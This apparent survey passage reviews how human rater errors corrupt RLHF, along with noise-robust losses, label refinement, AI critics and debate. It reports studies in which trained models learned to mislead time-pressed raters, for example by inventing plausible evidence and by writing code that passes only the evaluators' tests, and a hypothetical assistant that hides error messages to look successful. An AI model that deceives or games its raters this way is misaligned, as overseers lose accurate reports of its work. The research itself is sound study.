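| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
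| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the readers' error rate rose above the 50% they would have reached by guessing, a sign of systematic error. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the programming result.

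Wen and colleagues also found that, on the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less than before training. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they had relied on those tests because the program was harder to read.

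Later work has put these findings in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may account for much of the result. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online discussion of the critique, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

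In the original paper, a control model trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This doesn't answer the critique, since an unusually exploitable reward would produce the same contrast. The ratings are still evidence that people under time pressure accept some kinds of wrong answer more than others, and that training can teach a model to produce those kinds. But they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training does so. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

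### Errors from what raters cannot see

Even a careful rater with unlimited time will make mistakes if the relevant facts are out of view. The robotic hand that hovered between the camera and the object fooled raters this way. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the problem, in which raters see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest and choose the output with the higher expected reward under that belief. With enough labels, the reward model learns how good each output looks to the raters, and the policy maximises that.

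One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error message is worth 0, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −1, because the user will waste time finding the fault. If raters who see a clean log think there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, they will value that log at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. About 98% of them will then choose a hidden failure over a visible one, although the hidden failure is worse. Raters would stop rewarding clean logs from failed installations only if they put the chance of success below one in six.

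Lang and colleagues call this result deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy's behaviour looks better than it is. The term doesn't imply that the system intends to deceive anyone.

The same belief also leads the rater to undervalue honest success. A successful installation with a clean log is worth 5 but looks worth only 3.8. Suppose the assistant could prove its success with a long, cluttered log that wastes user time worth 0.5. The rater would see its full value of 4.5 and prefer it to the clean log, even though the clean log is better. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. They prove that if what raters see is determined entirely by what happened, a policy that looks best to raters but is not best by the true reward must show at least one of these two faults.

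The raters in this model don't update their beliefs as the policy changes. If they knew exactly how often the current policy hides errors, and reasoned perfectly, their average judgement would be correct. Developers could also fit the reward model to what raters believed when they chose, and in small experiments this improved the policy. But this requires knowing the raters' beliefs, and even then the labels are sometimes compatible with several different rewards.

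### Errors from beliefs about the system's abilities

Raters may see everything in a clip and still misjudge it because they overestimate or underestimate the system's ability. For example, driving fast along a cliff edge is the better choice for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect preference labels.

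In one study, one group of participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, and another watched the car drift between lanes and crash. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Participants who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis excluded 121 of the 259 people recruited, mostly because they failed attention checks, and used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

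A simulation shows how much the effect could lower an agent's return. An agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding a cliff, and it took a random action some fraction of the time. The simulated raters chose the path that would be better for an agent with the level of randomness they assumed. When half of the agent's actions were random, its average return was −8.5 if raters assumed it took no random actions, compared with −7.4 if they assumed the right level. The agent trained on the mistaken raters' labels learned to walk close to the cliff and often fell off. Underestimating the agent also lowered its return. An agent that took no random actions got 7.9 when raters assumed the right level and 3.5 when they assumed that half of its actions were random.

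Accurate beliefs about the agent did not always give the best result. When 10% of actions were random, raters who assumed a flawless agent produced a return of 3.1, while raters with the right assumption produced only 1.5. The experiment supports telling raters about large limitations in the system but gives little reason to worry about small misjudgements.

### Errors from the rater's state

The conditions in which people work may also shift their preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under lasting stress may come to favour a different style of response, such as immediate and intense emotional validation. They propose ways to look for this effect but have not measured it.

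If raters' moods vary from person to person and day to day, their effects on choices act like random error and average out around a stable preference. If many raters work under the same stress for months, the resulting shift in their choices stays in the data. Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a soothing response and a measured one, stressed raters choose the soothing one 70% of the time, and stressed raters supply 40% of the labels. The soothing response then gets 58% of all labels. At an optimization pressure of 5, a policy that began with an even split would produce the soothing response 83% of the time.

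Checks based on agreement between raters would miss a shift that all the raters share. But there is little evidence that such a shift occurs. Most public reports of strain among annotators concern people who moderate harmful content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that much less is known about people who compare chatbot responses. Some workers may do both jobs, and strain from one could affect the other. Testing this would require records of workload and earlier tasks, which public datasets usually lack.

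### Does robustness to wrong labels extend to human bias?

Neural networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong, and some people take this as a reason not to worry much about biased raters. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. Their best network still recognised more than 90% of new digits. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that, with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if the share of uniformly random wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. For a choice between two outputs, the limit is 50%.

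The usual reply is that these results apply to random errors, whereas human errors are systematic. A reward model that predicts raters' choices as well as possible must also predict their mistakes, and a policy that maximises the predicted ratings will tend to produce responses that raters mistakenly rate highly.

The reply is slightly too broad, because some patterns of error are harmless. Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong digits, including those that networks most often confuse with the right one. With 20 bad labels for every good one, accuracy was about the same as with uniform errors, provided that the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. In these experiments, though, the wrong label depended only on which digit the image showed, so no particular style of handwriting was consistently mislabelled.

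Human raters do have such blind spots. Suppose they err on 10% of ordinary pairs but on 60% of pairs that set an agreeable falsehood against a correction, and that the latter make up a tenth of the data. The overall error rate is 15%, far below the limit of 50%, but the reward model will still learn to prefer the falsehood because most labels on that kind of pair are wrong. The overall error rate therefore isn't enough to settle the dispute, because the majority of labels must be right on each recognisable kind of pair.

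By that standard, the evidence partly supports both sides. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on 60 to 70% of prompts. Selecting more strongly for reward made responses more truthful on those prompts and less truthful on the rest. Xu and colleagues saw a collapse when a feature-based rule reversed only 10% of the labels, a far worse result than the robustness findings would suggest.

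The two settings also differ in how people use the trained model. An image classifier that fails on one digit in ten will be wrong about a tenth of the time, because it has no control over which digits it sees. But a reward model that is right on 90% of comparisons doesn't guarantee that 90% of the policy's outputs will be good, because the policy chooses those outputs.

The penalty is a further reason for optimism only when the bonus is small. It then keeps a language model close to its mostly reasonable starting behaviour, so raters' bias would produce some extra flattery and nothing worse. If a behaviour with a bonus of 0.4 appears in one response in a million, a pressure of 5 raises it to only about seven in a million. But the hidden error message had an apparent advantage of 3.8 over the visible one. Even if the assistant initially hid the message in only one failed installation in a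 million, the exact optimum at the same pressure would hide it in more than 99% of them.

Real training may never get that far, because the algorithm can only reinforce behaviour that appears among the sampled responses. Ouyang's team used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, so a one-in-a-million behaviour would probably not have appeared unless they sampled each prompt many times. Models often agree with the user from the start, which may be why sycophancy is the best-documented result of rater bias.

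## Reducing error without AI assistance

Developers can reduce the damage from wrong labels without AI assistance by buying more labels, cleaning the ones they have, training with a loss function that allows for flipped labels, or changing what raters compare. Most of these methods deal with random error, and several make systematic error worse.

### Repeating labels

The simplest remedy is to have three people judge each pair and use the majority's choice. If each rater is wrong 25% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

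3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%

The money spent on having three raters label each pair would buy single labels on three times as many pairs, which is usually better value. If each label is flipped at random with probability ε, it is worth (1 − 2ε)² of an error-free label. At an error rate of 25%, a team that can afford 3,000 judgements could get single labels on 3,000 pairs, worth 750 error-free labels, or majority labels on 1,000 pairs, worth about 470.

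Part of the loss comes from discarding the vote counts. A unanimous vote is wrong only 3.6% of the time, but a 2–1 vote is wrong 25% of the time, no better than a single rater. Giving unanimous votes more weight makes the 1,000 pairs worth about 520 error-free labels. The team can instead ask a third rater only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majority with an average of 2.4 judgements per pair, so the budget covers about 1,260 pairs, worth about 600 error-free labels.

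If preparing a pair takes more than about 1.25 times as much effort as judging it once, for example because a physical robot has to perform both clips, collecting three votes per pair is more efficient than collecting one. Majority labels also shrink reward gaps less, raising the upper limit on a single pair's fitted gap from 1.1 to 1.7. Labelling more pairs once each can't raise that limit.

Voting helps only if raters make different mistakes. In the earlier example, 69% of hurried raters preferred the smoother summary with the wrong profit figure, and a majority of three such raters would choose it 77% of the time. Voting also exaggerates the majority's lead when raters differ in taste, turning a 60–40 split into 65–35.

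### Removing doubtful pairs

A team that already has its labels can try discarding the least reliable ones. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested this on their simulated labellers. They used the gold reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the chance that the better output in each pair would win, then trained only on pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4, removed more than half of the pairs.

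At that threshold, filtering improved the policy at every error rate when the labels came from the stochastic or Gaussian labeller, whose mistakes fall mostly on close pairs. It did not help with random flips, because it reduced the number of labels without changing the error rate. A threshold of 0.99 discarded so much data that performance fell with all three labellers.

The experiment probably overstates what a developer could achieve, because it took its confidence scores from the gold reward model. A developer with that model could relabel every pair correctly. In practice, the scores would come from a reward model trained on the noisy labels. Wu's experiment on HH-RLHF suggests that the pairs such a model scores as close can contain much of the useful information, which discarding them could lose.

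Gao, Alon and Metzler found that stronger regularisation could not replace filtering. Raising the penalty weight β did not offset the errors and in some cases lowered the win rate. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the win rate considerably.

### Reversing suspect labels

A label that is probably wrong still contains information, because its opposite is probably right. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for such labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders, then averaged the ten models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt.

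The average score gaps often matched common sense. Two nearly identical questions about someone's running plans had an average gap of 0.003, while a refusal to reveal a singer's home address scored 9.2 above a response that gave one. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning that the models on average gave the higher score to the response labeled as worse, even though they had been trained on those labels.

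The researchers compared labels on held-out pairs with GPT-4's judgements to check whether a negative average indicated a wrong label. The two agreed on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reversing the labels in the lowest group would raise agreement with GPT-4 to 83.6%. A reward model trained only on the lowest fifth of the training pairs did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels improved it.

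Cleaning the labels also made reinforcement learning steadier. When the researchers removed the penalty for diverging from the starting policy, divergence rose sharply and erratically late in training with the original labels, but at a constant rate with reversed or softened labels. GPT-4-turbo rated the policies trained on the cleaned labels as much less harmful than the one trained on the original labels, with a smaller gain in helpfulness.

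These tests show closer agreement with GPT-4, which may not mean closer agreement with people. The reward model trained on the uncleaned data scored higher on the dataset's own held-out labels than the models trained on cleaned data. Wang and colleagues say this is because it learned the dataset's errors. That is plausible, but neither result can count as an improvement until someone decides which set of labels is right.

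Reversing labels can also remove genuine choices. In the earlier example with a gap of 2.2 and a 20% flip rate, about three in ten labels for the worse output were genuine. Reversing every label for the worse output would make the labels unanimous and push the fitted gap above its true size.

RIME, the algorithm that learned backflips from novices' labels, filters labels while the reward model is training. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so a label with an unusually high loss is suspect. RIME keeps labels with a low loss, reverses those with an extremely high loss and leaves out the rest, repeating the process as the reward model changes. Cheng and colleagues also train the reward model on the robot's early exploration before the first labels arrive, because a poor initial filter would pass its mistakes on to later rounds.

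### Correcting the loss for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for flips on average without trying to identify them. Let L(A) be the ordinary DPO loss if the label favours output A, and L(B) the loss if it favours B. Suppose A is the correct label, and a random flip changes it to B with probability ε. The aim is to find a corrected loss, C, whose average over flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label:

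(1 − ε) × C(A) + ε × C(B) = L(A)

The same must hold with A and B exchanged, for pairs where B is correct. Solving the two equations gives

C(A) = [(1 − ε) × L(A) − ε × L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction removes the expected contribution of flipped labels, and the division restores the original scale.

Suppose the policy's implied score for the accurate summary, A, is currently 1.05 higher than for B. The ordinary loss is then 0.30 for a label that favours A and 1.35 for one that favours B. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are:

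- **If the label stands:** (0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 1.35) / 0.6 = −0.05
- **If a flip reverses it:** (0.8 × 1.35 − 0.2 × 0.30) / 0.6 = 1.70

Their average is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.30, which is the loss on the correct label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.51.

The formula requires ε, which developers rarely know. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out labels, but real held-out labels contain errors too.

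When a pair has only one label, training can also lower the corrected loss without limit by widening the gap in that label's favour. In ordinary DPO, the weight of an update never exceeds 1 and shrinks towards zero once the policy agrees with the label. Robust DPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every update, which is 0.33 at a 20% flip rate and 2 at 40%. The constant is added for wrong labels as well as right ones, so the method depends on having enough labels for the wrong ones to cancel out.

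The correction doesn't recover the information lost to flipped labels. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis of a simplified class of policies, robust DPO still needs more labels by the usual factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

In the main experiment, GPT-2-large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. With 40% of the 10,000 training labels flipped, DPO scored 0.88 and robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO with no labels flipped. The correction also works for training a separate reward model, where it raised the score after reinforcement learning from 0.78 to 0.94.

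The gain was smaller on real labels from HH-RLHF. Llama-2-7B improved on its starting policy's win rate by 51% with robust DPO and 46% with DPO. The researchers tried four values of ε for robust DPO and kept the one with the best accuracy on test pairs, which gave that method a slight advantage.

### Label smoothing and symmetric losses

Label smoothing is an older method with a similar formula, but it adds the reverse loss where robust DPO subtracts it:

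(1 − ε) × L(A) + ε × L(B)

Label smoothing with ε = 0.2 treats each label as 80% of a vote for the chosen output and 20% for the other. This discourages overconfidence, but if random flips have already shrunk the reward gaps, smoothing shrinks them further. In the film-review test, DPO with smoothing scored 0.83, lower than ordinary DPO, but smoothing a separate reward model raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.87.

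Another approach avoids the need to know ε. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which the value on a label and the value on its reverse always add up to the same constant, K. If ℓ is the loss on the correct label, the average loss under random flips is

(1 − ε) × ℓ + ε × (K − ℓ) = (1 − 2ε) × ℓ + εK

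With some losses, such as the sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + e^gap), flipped labels only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same policy still has the lowest loss. Under the sigmoid loss, a label has little effect on a policy that strongly contradicts it. A misclick on an easy pair therefore does little damage, but a correct label also does little to fix a confident mistake.

Training with a symmetric loss also captures only which output is better, not how much better it is. With unlimited labels, the sigmoid loss keeps widening the reward gap between outputs A and B whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer A. Reinforcement learning and DPO both depend on the size of these gaps, so a slight preference can have too much influence unless training stops early or the policy can't fit the labels closely.

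### A separate flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that all pairs have the same flip rate. Their loss is

−log[(1 − εₓ) × p + εₓ × (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of the labelled choice under the policy's implied scores, and εₓ is the estimated chance that the pair's label is flipped. A small model estimates εₓ from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are to the policy, and the policy's implied scores. A label with εₓ = 0.5 has no effect on training, and above 0.5 training moves the policy towards the rejected response.

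Training starts with a warm-up phase for the flip model, then alternates between the policy and the flip model. The warm-up matters because the two models learn from each other's estimates. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, skipping the warm-up lowered the win rate by 6 to 30 percentage points, depending on how often training switched between the models.

The table below compares the losses for the two summaries at ε = 0.2. The last column shows the gap that training with each loss would produce from unlimited labels if the true gap is 2.2.

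| Loss | Label stands | Label flipped | Average | Learned gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.51 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | −0.05 | 1.70 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| Sigmoid | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.36 | Grows without limit |
| Flip probability per pair, with εₓ = 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 2.2 |

Only robust DPO and the loss with a per-pair flip probability recover the true gap, and both need the right flip rate. The second loss is never negative, and its value for any single label is at most −log εₓ, or 1.6 in this example.

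### How much the new losses gained

Nishimori's team and Xu's team both compared several of these losses on language models with 40% of the labels flipped. Nishimori's team flipped labels at random and measured win rates against reference responses, while Xu's team flipped them based on features of the responses and measured win rates against the starting policy.

| Loss | Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF, random flips | Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback, random flips | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, feature-based flips | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback, feature-based flips |
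|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary DPO | 79.6% | 55.5% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Label smoothing | 79.7% | 54.4% | 56.1% | 34.6% |
| Robust DPO | 79.7% | 55.2% | 55.9% | 36.7% |
| Sigmoid | 82.1% | 60.7% | – | – |
| Flip probability per pair | – | – | 68.5% | 59.0% |

Robust DPO was no better than ordinary DPO in the random-flip tests, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. This may be because the labels contained too little information. At a 40% flip rate, their 20,000 labels were about as informative as 800 error-free ones, and no correction can add the missing information. The film-review labels were only as informative as about 400, but telling positive reviews from negative ones is much easier than judging helpfulness.

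The sigmoid loss did better. On UltraFeedback, it beat DPO by 5.2 points at a 40% flip rate, but it also led by 3.0 points with no added flips, so more than half of its advantage may be unrelated to them. Some of that 3-point lead could come from resistance to errors already in the dataset, or the loss may suit this model better.

Estimating a flip probability for each pair brings much larger gains, but the test favoured the method. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a model of the same form as the one that estimates them, using the same kinds of features, although they made the task harder by letting the estimator see only the responses' lengths. When they added no flips, so that any errors were already in the data, the method's win rate matched DPO's on UltraFeedback and was less than 2 points higher on HH_Golden. The method is therefore a good choice for errors that follow a simple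 visible rule, but there is little evidence yet that it corrects the errors real raters make.

### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

The methods so far try to extract a better policy from faulty comparisons. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use the comparisons to improve the demonstrations, the example answers that a model learns from before preference training. These contain mistakes too, and the model learns to copy them. The researchers' method, iterative label refinement, has five steps:

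1. Train the model on the existing demonstrations.
2. Have it write an alternative response to each prompt.
3. Ask a rater to compare the alternative with the existing demonstration.
4. If the rater prefers the alternative, replace the demonstration with it.
5. Train a new model on the updated set, and repeat.

The researchers first simulated unreliable people with small language models. One small model wrote flawed demonstrations, another made flawed comparisons, and a larger model learned from both. The models had 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. After training on the flawed demonstrations, the larger model did better than the small model that wrote them, but much worse than when it learned from correct ones.

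Several rounds of DPO brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. Label refinement improved the model more than DPO did in all four combinations of task and model size. DPO did improve the mathematics model when the comparisons always picked the better answer, so errors in the comparisons had limited DPO's gains.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a strong penalty to keep the policy from exploiting their errors. But a strong penalty also keeps the policy close to the starting policy, which has learned mistakes from the demonstrations. Label refinement trains on new data in each round, so it can change the model a great deal without needing a weak penalty.

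A wrong comparison also does limited damage under this method. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations and 65% of the alternatives are correct, independently of each other. If raters pick the correct response in 75% of the pairs where only one is correct, 74% of the updated demonstrations will be correct. If they choose at random, 62.5% will still be correct. The real gains would be smaller, since a model that learned from the demonstrations will repeat some of their mistakes.

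The researchers then tested label refinement on general instruction-following, with demonstrations and comparisons that people produced under time pressure. It again improved a 70-billion-parameter model and did better than DPO. This makes the result more credible, because hurried people may make different errors than small models do. But the human study covers only one task, and the researchers did not compare their method with reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. They found that when both demonstrations and comparisons are reliable, DPO works well and refinement is unnecessary.

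### Errors that look like preferences

Ye and colleagues point out that errors on complex tasks tend to come from faulty reasoning or social bias, which makes them systematic. Their own method only partly protects against such errors. In the example above, if raters picked the correct response in only 40% of the pairs where one was correct, because the wrong ones were more persuasive, the share of correct demonstrations would fall from 60% to 58%.

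The other methods can strengthen a shared mistake. In the example where 69% of raters prefer the smooth summary with the wrong profit figure, a reward model trained on the raters' labels will prefer it too, so the 31% of labels that are right will look suspect. Reversing those would make all the labels wrong. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 would treat some of the correct labels as flipped and widen the gap in favour of the wrong summary from 0.8 to 1.5. Smoothing would reduce the gap to about 0.5, but the wrong summary would still score higher.

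Nishimori and colleagues' proof applies to a rater who makes more mistakes when the better response is on the left, if the responses appear in random order. The researchers suggest that their method also covers systematic errors such as always preferring GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's. But the proof requires an error rate below 50% in each direction, and a rater who always chooses GPT-4 is wrong every time GPT-3.5's response is better. If GPT-4 has a recognisable style, the reward model can learn to reward that style. The researchers acknowledge that they assume errors are unrelated to the content of the pair.

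Estimating a flip probability for each pair doesn't solve this problem either, at least with the features that Xu and colleagues chose. Those features record how much two responses differ in length but not which is longer, so the flip model can represent raters who make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not raters who prefer longer responses.

Telling a shared error from a preference requires information from outside the labels, as does the agreement penalty in the previous section. Developers can ask experts to check a sample of one kind of pair, such as pairs that set a fluent answer against a clumsy but more accurate one. About 100 such pairs are enough to distinguish an error rate of 60% from an even split. If raters are wrong more often than right, developers can discard their labels on that kind of pair or pay experts to replace them. But developers must first suspect that a feature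 such as fluency misleads raters, and the experts must notice the flaws that the raters missed.

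## Helping raters find flaws with AI critiques and debate

Experts can correct mistakes that most raters share, but they are expensive and may overlook the same flaws. Another option is an AI critic, a model that reads an output and lists possible problems for the rater to check before judging it.

AI critiques can help raters because checking a flaw is often easier than finding it. Suppose a summary of a long annual report gives the previous year's profit as the current figure. A rater without help has to compare every figure in the summary with the report to find the error. If an AI critic points to the profit figure and quotes the line it came from, the rater only has to look up that line. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) compares this to the distinction in the theory of computation between finding a solution and verifying one.

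The shortcut covers only the flaws that the critic mentions. If the critic lists none, the rater can't confirm that the summary is sound without doing the full comparison. Checks can also fail, and the guarantees that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives for this kind of checking depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly.

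### Training a critic

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained their critic by fine-tuning a language model to imitate critiques that people had written of model-written summaries. They also trained the same model to write summaries and to predict whether a summary had a flaw.

The model's critiques left out some of the flaws it could detect, so those flaws never reached the rater. When the researchers paired an honest summary with a misleading one, the model's direct estimates of whether each had a flaw identified the honest one more reliably than its best critiques did.

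Reinforcement learning can improve on imitation, but it needs people to judge which critiques are good, and they may reward a confident critique of a flaw that doesn't exist. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reduced this problem by planting flaws. They trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, to review computer code in four steps:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describes it, as if they had caught it in a review.
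2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times and aims for a bug that it misses at least once.
3. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one caught the planted bug, what else it missed, whether it invented problems and how good it was overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score highly.

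The planted bug gives contractors a known answer to judge against. They agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests. But planted bugs differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself, so a critic may become good at finding the wrong kind of bug.

Rewarding a critic only for reaching the right verdict is riskier. A critic that compares two responses will name the better one half the time by guessing, so training can reinforce a bad critique that happened to end in the right answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, add a reward for the critique itself when the verdict is right. A second model, first trained on human-written critiques, lists the points that a good critique should cover. If the critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, the extra reward is proportional to

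2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three of five points right, omits one and misstates one scores 0.67. If it omitted the last two points, it would score 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. This method trains reward models that write critiques, and the researchers did not test whether those critiques help people.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to write as many critiques of a summary as they could, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt or edit them. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their honest best, and from people who deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw.

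The model's critiques made people more critical of its own summaries. Unaided raters found flaws in 54% of the summaries and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted raters found flaws in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. These figures alone don't show that the extra criticism was justified, since the raters adopted many of the model's critiques and edited only 15% of the ones they used.

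The deliberately misleading summaries were a better test because their writers had recorded the flaw. Assisted raters found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided raters. The writers also judged the other critiques and found about the same share valid from assisted raters (71%) as from unaided raters (73%).

Assisted raters wrote more critiques, and a similar share were invalid, so they also wrote more invalid ones. Raters wrote 0.96 valid critiques per summary with assistance and 0.62 without. The shares above imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with assistance and 0.23 without, an increase of roughly 70%. Assisted raters still missed more than half of the recorded flaws.

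### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with the contractors who supplied training data for ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and the contractors reviewed two sets of code, one with planted bugs and one with natural mistakes that an earlier rater had caught.

The critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred the AI critiques to the human ones 63% of the time on natural mistakes and more than 80% on planted bugs. The researchers don't claim that the contractors were the best available reviewers. They attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to their limited knowledge of particular software libraries.

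The critic also invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections than people did. When contractors started from the critic's draft and could delete or add comments, they missed fewer serious problems than contractors working alone and invented fewer bugs than the critic. They did not catch more problems than the critic, though, and they still invented more bugs than unaided contractors. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so their main contribution was removing false alarms.

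Developers can adjust the balance between finding real bugs and avoiding invented ones. CriticGPT generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage the critique comments on. A larger bonus leads to longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for collecting preference labels.

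They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second raters did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the effect of showing critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. If those were a quarter of all the answers and included every one that second raters would have marked down anyway, unaided raters would also have marked down 24% of them.

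### Issues in answers about climate change

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) used AI assistance in a setting closer to ordinary rating. In 2023, people with relevant education scored AI answers to climate change questions on eight qualities, including accuracy and completeness. GPT-4 wrote a critique for each quality. For the four that concerned knowledge, it had to support any objection with a quotation from Wikipedia.

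To measure whether the critiques exposed real issues, the researchers wrote 30 examples that each contained a specific issue. A majority of three raters caught 23 of the issues (77%) with assistance and 18 (60%) without, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the main study, raters who had seen critiques in earlier tasks reported more issues than raters who never had, even when no critique was shown. The researchers think raters learn from assistance. The raters may also have learned to expect faults, and the main study had no correct answers to test this against.

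Raters gave higher scores to answers when they found the critique unhelpful, which suggests they did not follow it blindly. Bulian and colleagues still warn that a critic may convince raters of issues that don't exist. The danger is greater if every rater sees the same critique, because their mistakes are not independent and a majority vote may not remove them.

### Finding more flaws and judging better

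Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee better choices between two outputs. Suppose one summary has a serious flaw and the other is sound. Let d be the chance that the rater notices the real flaw, and f the chance that the rater comes to believe in an equally serious flaw in the sound summary. The rater picks the summary that seems to have no flaw, and guesses if both or neither seem flawed. If the two events are independent,

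accuracy = ½ + (d − f) / 2

If raters caught flaws at the same rates as they did in the misleading summaries, and the critic invented none, assistance would raise accuracy from 63.5% to 72.5%. But if the critic also convinced raters that 20% of the sound summaries had a serious flaw, accuracy would be 62.5%, slightly worse than without help.

The experiments on critics mostly measured d. Every program in the two CriticGPT tests had a known bug, and every one of the 30 climate examples had an issue, so these tests can't measure how often an assisted rater would reject sound work. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce consistent biases, but they did not train a policy on the assisted labels to check.

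Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure how accurately raters chose between answers, using the verdict of five unaided people as the standard. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single rater's accuracy. Model-written critiques produced a small gain that was within the noise, and the researchers switched to counting critiques. Their standard may have hidden some of the benefit, because a rater who chose correctly after a critique revealed a flaw that most of the five had missed would have been marked wrong.

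### Debate

A single critic does not help the rater spot the critic's own mistakes. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Suppose one debater defends the summary that gives last year's profit by quoting the line containing that figure. The other debater can quote the column heading, which shows that the figure is for the previous year. A lone adviser arguing for the same summary would leave out the heading. Researchers call the lone-adviser arrangement consultancy and compare debate with it, usually assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

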